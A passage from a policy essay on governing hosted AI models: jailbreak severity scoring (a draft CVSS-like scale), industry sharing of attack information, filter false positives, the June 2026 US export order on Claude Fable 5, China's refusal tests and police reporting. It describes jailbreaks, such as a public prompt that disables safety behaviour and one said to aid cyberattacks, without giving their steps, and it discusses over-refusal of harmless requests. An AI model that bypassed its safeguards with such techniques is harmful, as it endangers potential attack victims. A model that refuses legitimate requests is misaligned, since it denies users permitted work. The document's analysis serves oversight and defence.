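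Other industries already work this way. Airlines keep passenger records, check identities and deny boarding. Some governments make telephone and internet companies keep data about their customers' activity, and cloud companies have legal duties concerning child sexual abuse material.

Heim and colleagues focus on firms that rent out computers for very large AI projects. In a footnote, they exclude services that offer ready-made models from their definition, but add that the same roles could help if governments wanted to regulate such services.

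A company that only rents out chips can tell from billing and basic hardware data whether a customer is probably training a model and how much computation it has used. Without access to the customer's code, it can't tell what data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues count this limited view as an advantage because it protects confidentiality. A host that serves ready-made models, such as Bedrock, processes every prompt, so it could verify much more about how customers use a model, but only by inspecting what they write.

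Hosts also have commercial ties to the developers they would police. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and both sell their own models alongside Claude, so they might be too lenient with a partner or too strict with a rival. The one prominent case from 2026 is some evidence against leniency, since Amazon's own researchers found the way past Fable's filters in June.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

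That episode, which led to a government order against the model, also showed that companies and officials had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic thought this one was minor. It began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing. The scale was modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

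Some jailbreaks will always get through, so operators have to decide which to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

The draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), scores a technique on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Scores low | Scores high |
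|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
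| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Reviewers add the four scores, and the total gives a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Because the scale is logarithmic, adding scores multiplies the quantities they represent. For example, if one technique does twice as much damage as another and twice as many attackers can use it, it is four times as bad.

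Under the draft, if a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Without this rule, simply adding the scores would give a high level to a well-known, easy jailbreak that works everywhere but gives attackers no new capability.

Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They may raise it if, for example, the technique has already revealed a dangerous flaw in widely used software, no fix is likely soon, or the technique becomes worse when combined with another known jailbreak. This stops a company from lowering a bad result afterwards, although the company could still score the axes too leniently to begin with.

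*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while getting a model to produce a database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

#### The Log4Shell example

The draft's appendix illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a popular Java logging program that became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, capability gain would have been high. If the jailbreak worked on nothing else, breadth would have been zero, but reviewers could still have raised the final level because that one output was so dangerous.

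Now suppose someone uses a jailbreak to make a present-day model find Log4Shell. The model has done the same thing as in the previous case, but every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

This is sensible for judging whether a particular jailbreak helps attackers today, but it works less well as an industry standard because the least careful company would set the baseline for the rest. If that company releases a capable model with hardly any safeguards, attackers gain less from jailbreaking other companies' models, and the scores of those jailbreaks fall.

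The technique from Amazon's report would probably score at or near zero on the scale, since much weaker models could do the same. That score may well be right. But the company whose model was in dispute led the drafting of the scale within weeks of the dispute, so the scale would need an outside owner before governments could rely on it.

#### Criticism and a successor

Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, argues that companies that maintain the scale for their own models will have the same credibility problem as software vendors who score their own flaws. It would prefer that a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards, maintain the scale. OWASP is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System, then at version 0.8. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, as are people from NIST, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic.

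The newsletter also objects that the draft ignores where a model is used. The same jailbreak may do little harm in a customer-service chatbot but a lot of harm in an agent that can change a company's production systems. This is true, though a developer can't know everywhere customers will use its model. The developer could score the technique, and each customer could adjust the score for its own systems. CVSS already allows such adjustments, but by the newsletter's account most organisations never make them. The newsletter adds that the US cybersecurity agency has stopped using CVSS scores to set deadlines for fixing flaws in federal systems, partly because the scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw.

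In its June announcement, Anthropic specifies a definite response only for the top severity level. At that level, which includes jailbreaks already causing devastating harm to power grids or banks, Anthropic will start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the system is also modelled on CVSS and grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft. More companies would back a Forum standard than a Glasswing one, but they would still be rating their own models.

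A scale is also of little use if nobody reports the jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers who find one have no safe and reliable way to report it to the company. Anthropic has opened a reporting programme for Fable on HackerOne, a platform for such reports. A researcher whose technique works on five companies' models would need a similar programme at each.

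### Sharing what operators learn

Operators can also tell each other what they learn about attacks. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, and in February 2026 it published a progress update. Because members share this information in confidence, outsiders have little evidence of how many attacks the agreement has prevented.

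Online services have shared information about child sexual abuse for much longer. Their basic tool is the kind of fingerprint matching that Apple planned for iPhones. An ordinary hash would miss a copy with one altered pixel, so in 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which gives similar fingerprints for resized or compressed copies. Companies can share the fingerprints without exchanging the images.

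This works because a person has examined the original image and possessing it is illegal almost everywhere. But people can reword a prompt endlessly, and the same sentence can come from a criminal or a toxicologist. Operators would therefore have to share descriptions of techniques, examples for training classifiers, or details of the people involved.

In 2023 the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child abuse, set up a programme called Lantern, through which members share signals such as email addresses, usernames and the code words that abusers use. A signal alone doesn't prove abuse, so each company is supposed to investigate and apply its own policy. During the pilot, the file-storage company Mega shared web addresses that Meta used to find and remove more than 10,000 Facebook profiles and pages and Instagram accounts. Meta would presumably have missed many of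 these without the tip. The total doesn't show how many removals were mistakes.

The harm from a mistake depends heavily on what the operators share. If one operator mistakenly shares a harmless prompt pattern, the others train on a bad example and perhaps block a few more requests. But if it shares an innocent customer's email address, that person may lose access to every operator's service.

Suppose ten operators each wrongly flag an honest customer with probability q = 0.0001. If each acts only on its own flags, a customer of all ten has a 0.01% chance of losing any particular service. If all ten close an account whenever any one of them raises a flag, the chance of losing every service is

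1 − (1 − q)^10 ≈ 0.1%.

The customer is ten times as likely to lose access to a given service and cannot switch to another. The operators could require flags from two companies before anyone acts. The chance of two false flags would be only about 45q², or one in two million, if the companies' mistakes were independent, but they would not be, because a malware analyst's requests look suspicious to every classifier. The people most at risk from a shared list are therefore those whom single filters already interrupt most.

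### Common categories and open classifiers

Operators can share definitions of hazards without sharing anything about customers. In 2024, MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, published hazard categories that include violent crime, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction and self-harm. Meta built its guard model Llama Guard 3 around these categories, so any gateway that uses Llama Guard, such as Cloudflare's, applies them too.

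The leading developers also agree on the outline of their safety policies. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The frameworks set capability thresholds and call for testing whether a model has reached them and adding safeguards if it has. The Forum acknowledges that setting these thresholds can be hard. So two companies can both block "high-risk cyber requests" but disagree about whether a request to look for flaws in one's own code counts as one. Anthropic changed its position on this between July and September.

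Open classifiers let companies share a tool while each sets its own rules. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that read a written policy along with the text they judge. An operator can change the policy without retraining the model, and two operators using the same model and policy should reach nearly the same decisions. Outsiders could then test those decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can be more accurate. Since attackers can practise on an open classifier, operators would probably want a private filter behind the shared one.

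Companies that share rules also need a common way to measure both missed attacks and refusals of harmless requests. If a standard counted only missed attacks, an operator could meet it by refusing nearly everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), an index launched in December, measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with one of its own that checks whether models still refuse when users try common attack techniques.

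### The experience of banks

Ansari cites the monitoring of bank transactions, which banks have done for decades, as a precedent for overseeing AI requests. Software flags unusual payments, staff review them, and the bank reports the suspicious ones to a government agency, which makes the reports available to the police.

Most alerts that banks review don't lead to a law enforcement inquiry. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, surveyed 19 of them in *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, equal to 4% of the alerts. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to an inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate held across all 19, about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry.

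The banks wanted lighter rules, so they had a reason to publish unflattering figures. Police can also use a report without contacting the bank that filed it. But Europol, the EU's police agency, also found a low yield, estimating in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that only about 10% of such reports in the EU led to further investigation.

The low yield matters more because the alerts can harm customers. A bank that overlooks a money launderer may have to pay an enormous fine, while turning away a small charity costs it almost nothing, so banks have avoided whole groups of customers, a practice known as de-risking. In a survey of US charities that work abroad, two-thirds had difficulty with banking, mostly delayed transfers, extra fees and demands for unusual documents (Eckert, Guinane and Hall, *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits*, 2017). About 10% reported that a bank had refused to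 open an account for them, and 6% that a bank had closed one. Some of the banks' suspicions may have been justified, but two-thirds of the sector can't plausibly be financing terrorism.

AI operators could easily end up in the same position. A three-person security firm brings in little revenue, and a single headline about an attack that used an operator's model could do the operator great damage. If shared rules penalise missed attacks but not wrongful refusals, operators will have good reason to drop such firms.

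Shared databases can make the problem worse. In 2014 HSBC closed the account of Finsbury Park Mosque in London. The mosque, once notorious for extremism, had been under new management since 2005. It later discovered that World-Check, a commercial database that many banks use to screen customers, still listed it under terrorism. Thomson Reuters, which owned the database, apologised in 2017 and paid £10,000 in damages. HSBC never said that the listing was its reason, which was part of the mosque's difficulty, because it could not correct a record it didn't know about.

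### Who writes the rules and who hears appeals

The largest developers want to write common rules themselves. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already in talks when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Its later report, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, says they hope to launch a standards body without government oversight by early 2027.

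These companies know the most about attacks on their own models, and they can act faster than a legislature. But a body they own would face the objection Resilient Cyber raised to the severity scale. A rival proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), objects that developers currently decide for themselves both how dangerous a model is and how much protection is enough. It would have US government agencies set common hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, much as they do for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check compliance.

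Besides confirming that a company has a filter, an auditor of shared filtering rules would have to send test requests through each host, since the same model may behave differently on Amazon's cloud and Google's. The auditor would also have to examine a random sample of refusals to estimate how many were mistaken. Companies now decide when to publish such figures and how to define them, as with Anthropic's two uses of its 85% reduction.

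Standards and audits do not help a person whom an operator has wrongly blocked. In 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and Google closed his account, which contained his email, photos and phone number. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to reopen the account. If companies had shared such decisions automatically, others might have blocked him too.

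For an appeal in a shared system to be fair, the person would need to know which company made the decision and under which category, and someone outside that company would need to be able to review it. If the appeal succeeded, every company that had received the signal would have to delete it. Otherwise the person would have to win the same appeal again at each company. People who reach a model through another firm's app, as the technician does, would need their own right to appeal.

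Operators will object that explanations help attackers. Banks make a similar argument, and US law forbids them from telling customers that a suspicious activity report has been filed. As a compromise, the UK has required banks since April 2026 to give most new customers 90 days' notice and a specific reason before closing an account, with exceptions for suspected crime. AI operators could likewise tell users the category without revealing the score or the words that triggered the filter, and reserve complete silence for live investigations.

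### Competition law

Companies that agree with each other not to serve someone may be breaking competition law, even if their purpose is good. In the 1930s, American dress designers formed a guild to stop manufacturers from copying their designs. Members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. The guild sent inspectors into shops, circulated lists of offenders and ran its own tribunals, which allowed appeals. In 1941, the US Supreme Court ruled against the guild in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC*, holding that the boycott would have been unlawful even if the copying was illegal.

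If AI companies jointly refused service to laboratories suspected of distillation, the situation would look uncomfortably similar, because large competitors would be acting together against firms that copy their products. Anthropic's filter category for help with competing AI models is a commercial term when Anthropic applies it alone, but it could keep new companies out of the market if the leading developers adopted it as a common rule.

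Sharing technical warnings carries much less risk. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise competition concerns, because such information is technical and very different from prices or business plans. Details of a new jailbreak technique seem to fit that description, but a list of customers to refuse does not.

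Heim and colleagues expected their scheme to have little effect on competition, since it covered only customers whose projects cost tens of millions of dollars or more. That reasoning doesn't apply to rules for individual requests, which would affect even the smallest software firms. The safest design is probably the one Lantern uses, in which companies share evidence and each decides for itself what to do. It also limits the damage from a false report, but only if companies investigate instead of copying one another's decisions.

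### Requiring several parties to agree

A few researchers have proposed going further, so that no company could run a powerful model alone. *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) suggests dividing a model's weights among several parties. Each party would hold some of the layers, and a request would have to pass through every party to produce an answer, so any of them could stop the model by refusing to run its part.

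The scheme fails if one party can cheaply rebuild the missing layers. The researchers tested this by removing parts of trained image-recognition and game-playing models and measuring how much training it took to restore their performance. The amount depended more on the type and position of the missing layers than on how many weights they contained. The researchers concluded that splitting might work where training is very expensive, as it is for today's strongest models.

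Speed and reliability are the main obstacles. Every token would have to travel between the parties' computers. If five parties each kept their systems running 99.9% of the time and their outages were independent, all five would be available at the same time 99.5% of the time. The model would be down for about 44 hours a year, compared with about 9 hours for a single operator.

An alternative would be to encrypt the weights and split the key, so that an enclave could load the model only if, say, three of five parties approved. They would vote once for each version of the model and its filter, and no single party could veto it. Anthropic's Specialized Access is loosely similar, in that Anthropic reviews each organisation together with the US government. Both approaches work only for decisions rare enough to wait for several people to agree, such as admitting an organisation or approving a new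 filter. Classifiers still have to handle individual requests.

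## What governments can require of operators

A developer can decline to follow an industry standard, but it must obey a government order or challenge it in court. In June 2026 the US government used such an order to decide who could send requests to two models, and both went offline worldwide. Other governments tell operators what to block, and police and courts have asked for text that operators store.

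### The June 2026 order on foreign nationals

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on June 9. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the US Commerce Department sent it a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

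Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its existing identity checks would not have solved the problem. Anthropic accepts driving licences, which don't establish citizenship. A foreign passport isn't conclusive either, because US export law doesn't treat lawful permanent residents as foreign.

Anthropic also doesn't know most of the people who use its models through other companies' apps. It could have asked the software firm in the earlier example where it was incorporated, but not where the technician was born. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* points out that such a rule could also cover internal tools and software agents that send requests automatically. A company might need a licence because a foreign contractor used an office assistant that passed one question to Fable.

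On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. For four days, some organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while Fable, the filtered version, stayed offline for everyone. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

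In the June 30 letter, Lutnick listed three commitments from Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to tell it about malicious activity. Anthropic published a more specific list. It said it would give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, show them its threat reports before publication, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It had already trained the extra classifier for Fable.

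Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer that sued over the order, objects that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. The firm isn't neutral, but its objection is fair because Anthropic can't easily tell what would count as a breach.

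### What the government and Anthropic said about the danger

The government did not explain its concern in the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays an account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic refused when the government asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official also blamed the company's response to the concerns.

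In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known. It argued that no developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. The statement does not mention an earlier request to withdraw Fable.

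The published evidence on the technical question mostly supports Anthropic. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same work, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. However, Anthropic ran those comparisons itself, and the government has not published its own assessment. The government also complained that Anthropic had refused a reasonable request to fix the problem, and no public record settles whether it did.

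In July, members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). S&P Global (2026) reports that he wouldn't confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department.

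### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to named customers in China. It had not previously applied one to everyone without US citizenship or permanent residence.

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground is an odd basis for denying Fable to ordinary users in countries such as Canada, even if it justifies keeping the model from Russian intelligence services.

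Export law can also treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export to that person's home country. Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might be trying to control:

| What the control covers | Whom it would affect | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who can obtain them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
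| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive them | The letter named two models, not kinds of answer |
| Any use of the running model | All foreign users | The government has not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export |

The letter seems to fall in the last row, where the government's case is weakest. Mayer Brown cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that using software over a network is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, which the House would have had little reason to do if BIS already had that power.

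The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, so giving them access amounts to releasing the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's readable source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rule on releases to foreigners in the US excludes that version. A court might still treat models differently, because Anthropic says Chinese companies have distilled Claude on a large scale.

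Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought there was at least a plausible legal basis. No court has decided the question. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

#### Objections to the process

Critics also objected to how the government made the decision. Kessler told Congress that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences, do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. The government didn't publish this letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that private orders leave the industry and the public unable to judge the threat.

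Ten days before the June 12 letter, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to show models to the government before release. The executive order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* says the letter amounted to the very system that the executive order had ruled out. Kessler's testimony partly supports this reading. Asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, he said companies now knew that BIS had tools to limit models' distribution.

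The government put pressure on OpenAI as well as Anthropic, though some observers suspected that it was singling Anthropic out. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that officials asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. They made this request before the model's launch, whereas Anthropic received an order three days after launching its own.

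There is a good argument for some emergency power of this kind. If a jailbreak let anyone attack a power grid, officials would need to act within hours and could not publish the technique. But the need for speed and secrecy doesn't explain the lack of criteria or of independent review afterwards. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

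Foreign customers had no say in the US order. The European Union had gained access to Mythos earlier in June after weeks of talks, and a Commission spokesman said the order underlined "Europe's need for technological sovereignty", according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (2026).

### The November rule on remote use of chips

In November 2026 BIS addressed a gap that Egan and Heim had described three years earlier, which let Chinese companies rent advanced chips they couldn't buy. The new rule, which took effect on November 19, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies based, or with an ultimate parent based, in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exporters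 now need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might divert them. Companies with headquarters in the US can qualify for an exclusion.

BIS (2026) says the purpose is to stop companies from avoiding existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. A rule published in the Federal Register in January had already required applicants for some chip licences to show that the recipient would screen remote users, and to list any of those users located in eight places, including China and Russia.

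| | June order on Fable and Mythos | November chip rule |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a licence | Giving a foreign national access to two models | Using advanced chips to supply significant computing power to certain companies |
| What the supplier has to know | Each user's citizenship or residence status | Where the customer and its parent company have their headquarters |
| Form | A private letter to one company | A published rule for all companies |
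| Duration | 18 days | In force since November 19 |

A data centre can look up a large customer's headquarters before it signs a contract, and it doesn't have to read anything the customer computes. An operator of a hosted model would have to check millions of people, many of whom it can't identify because they use the model through an app. The two measures also restrict different people. A Chinese citizen working for a French company could not use Fable in June, but the chip rule doesn't affect her employer.

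The rule is harder to apply to a Chinese company that rents no chips but buys an enormous number of answers from a hosted model. The company benefits from a great deal of computing power, so the outcome may depend on how BIS interprets "significant". Even a broad interpretation would not cover someone who sends one dangerous request.

### What China requires models to refuse and answer

China's government regulates the content of requests and answers much more directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to a model that a company uses only internally. Providers must not generate content that incites ethnic hatred or subversion of the state, among other things. If they discover illegal content, they have to stop producing it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. If they discover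 a user breaking the law, they have to warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep records and report the case.

Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the government. In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published detailed requirements for that assessment. A national standard with similar requirements, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

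An operator needs a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. Testers then draw samples:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Are the model's answers acceptable? | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
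| Does it refuse what it should refuse? | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer what it should answer? | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last test is unusual because it penalises over-refusal. A Chinese operator fails if its model refuses 16 or more of the 300 questions it should answer. These questions cover sensitive subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, as well as gender and health, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss politics. The guard model PGuard flagged about 14 or 15% of questions in over-refusal tests, and would fail if it flagged a similar share of these.

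The standard also requires answers to be acceptable to the state. Its first group of risks covers violations of "core socialist values" and includes damage to the country's image. The tests and filters that might stop instructions for a bomb therefore also enforce political censorship. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions on Chinese politics to Chinese and foreign models, and the Chinese models refused considerably more often.

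Under the 2024 requirements, operators must also suspend users who enter illegal or harmful content three times in a row or five times in a day. This makes false positives much more harmful. Suppose a history student sends 100 questions a day and the filter wrongly flags 5% of them. If the errors are independent, the student has a 56% chance of at least five flags on a given day. With a 1% error rate the chance is about 0.3%, so the effect of the rule depends heavily on how accurate the filter is on the subjects the student asks about.

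### EU duties while a model is in use

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. It mostly lets developers choose which filters to use. These duties continue after release. The European Commission can enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

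A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The code's examples of suitable safeguards include several controls on requests. A developer can filter inputs and outputs, train the model to refuse certain requests, or offer the model first to vetted users and widen access as the developer learns more. The code doesn't require developers to use all of these, and it sets no pass mark like China's 95%. Each developer writes its own framework, explains why the remaining risk is acceptable, and sends its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office, so two developers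 could comply with quite different filters.

Signatories also watch how people use their models after release, for instance by collecting user feedback and reports of incidents. If a model is involved in a serious incident, the developer has to send the AI Office a first report within a deadline that depends on the harm:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's weights
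- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

A developer can report a death only if it learns that its model was involved. It may have to learn this from the news or a customer if it stores no requests, or if a cloud host holds the records. The Act places these duties on the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, so a host such as Amazon doesn't take them on merely by serving Claude. The developer has to get the information it needs through its contract with the host.

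### When operators report users to the police

OpenAI sent a national clearing house about 75,000 legally required reports of apparent child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the same period of 2024, according to *WIRED*. The increase may reflect more users, more image uploads or better detection, as well as more abuse.

Operators generally have no such duty for threats of violence. US law allows but does not require a service to disclose a user's messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI said in August 2025 that if its systems detected a user planning to harm others, trained staff would review the conversation and might contact the police if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, to protect users' privacy.

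On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the user had described scenes of gun violence over several days, that about a dozen employees discussed the case, and that some wanted to tell the police. OpenAI decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent threat, and contacted Canadian police only after the attack. It then discovered that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban.

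Canada's minister for AI summoned OpenAI, which announced changes later that month. It would no longer expect a user to have named a target, a method and a time before it considered a referral. It would also ask experts in mental health and behaviour to help with difficult cases, set up a direct contact with Canadian police, and try harder to detect banned users who return. The company said it would have reported the account under the new rules.

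We can't know whether a report in June would have prevented an attack eight months later. The police would have had to take it seriously, find legal grounds to act and keep paying attention. Still, the ban alone achieved very little, because the operator closed one account but told nobody who could have visited the person.

A lower threshold also means many more reports about people who would never hurt anyone. In an invented example, an operator's staff review 10,000 worrying accounts a year, and ten of the users will later attack someone. Under a strict rule, staff report 200 people, including three of the future attackers, and under a looser rule they report 5,000, including eight. The looser rule therefore leads them to report five more attackers and 4,795 more harmless people, some of whom were writing fiction or were in distress. An unexpected police visit can be dangerous for someone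 in a mental health crisis.

Operators now face pressure to report people to the police but not to avoid needless reports, because a missed attacker becomes international news and a pointless police visit usually doesn't. Regulators could correct for this by making operators publish how many people they report and how many of those reports the police consider useful. Figures of this kind exist for bank reports in the EU and US because someone asked for them.

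### Court orders for stored conversations

Courts can also override an operator's promises to delete data, as in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI. In May 2025, the judge ordered the company to preserve chat logs because users who had copied articles might erase the evidence. The duty to keep new conversations lasted until late September.

The newspaper then asked to see conversations, and the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI argued that 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 relevant ones. The court replied that conversations without copied articles could still matter to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. A second judge upheld the order in January 2026, reasoning that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose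 calls the police have tapped.

Removing names doesn't make conversations anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL published search records in which numbers replaced users' names. Reporters at *The New York Times* soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches about her town, relatives and ailments. Unlike the readers of AOL's records, the newspaper's lawyers and experts are under a court order to protect the ChatGPT sample, but people tell chatbots far more than they type into a search box.

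Police can use prompts to identify a person as well as to learn about one. In October 2025 *Forbes* reported on what it called the first known US warrant for OpenAI user data. An undercover agent had been chatting with a suspected administrator of child abuse sites, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts. The agent then asked OpenAI for information about the account that had sent them. The prompts were harmless, and the user was suspected for other reasons. A broader warrant could cover everyone who had asked a particular question, which would expose curious and innocent users too.

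Short retention periods protect users by leaving fewer records for thieves to steal or for courts to demand, but this also hinders investigators. A court can still order an operator to start keeping records, as one did with OpenAI in 2025.

### Limits in the US Constitution

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025, *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*) examines what would happen if the US government made cloud companies report on customers who train large models. Some of its arguments also apply to requests sent to hosted models, but others depend on encryption that ordinary requests lack.

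#### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't restrict private companies, but a company that searches mainly to help the government may become its agent. Lu points out that courts have usually let online services search for child abuse images because the services had their own business reasons and no law required them to search. Courts disagree about when a company becomes an agent, so the outcome of a new case is hard to predict.

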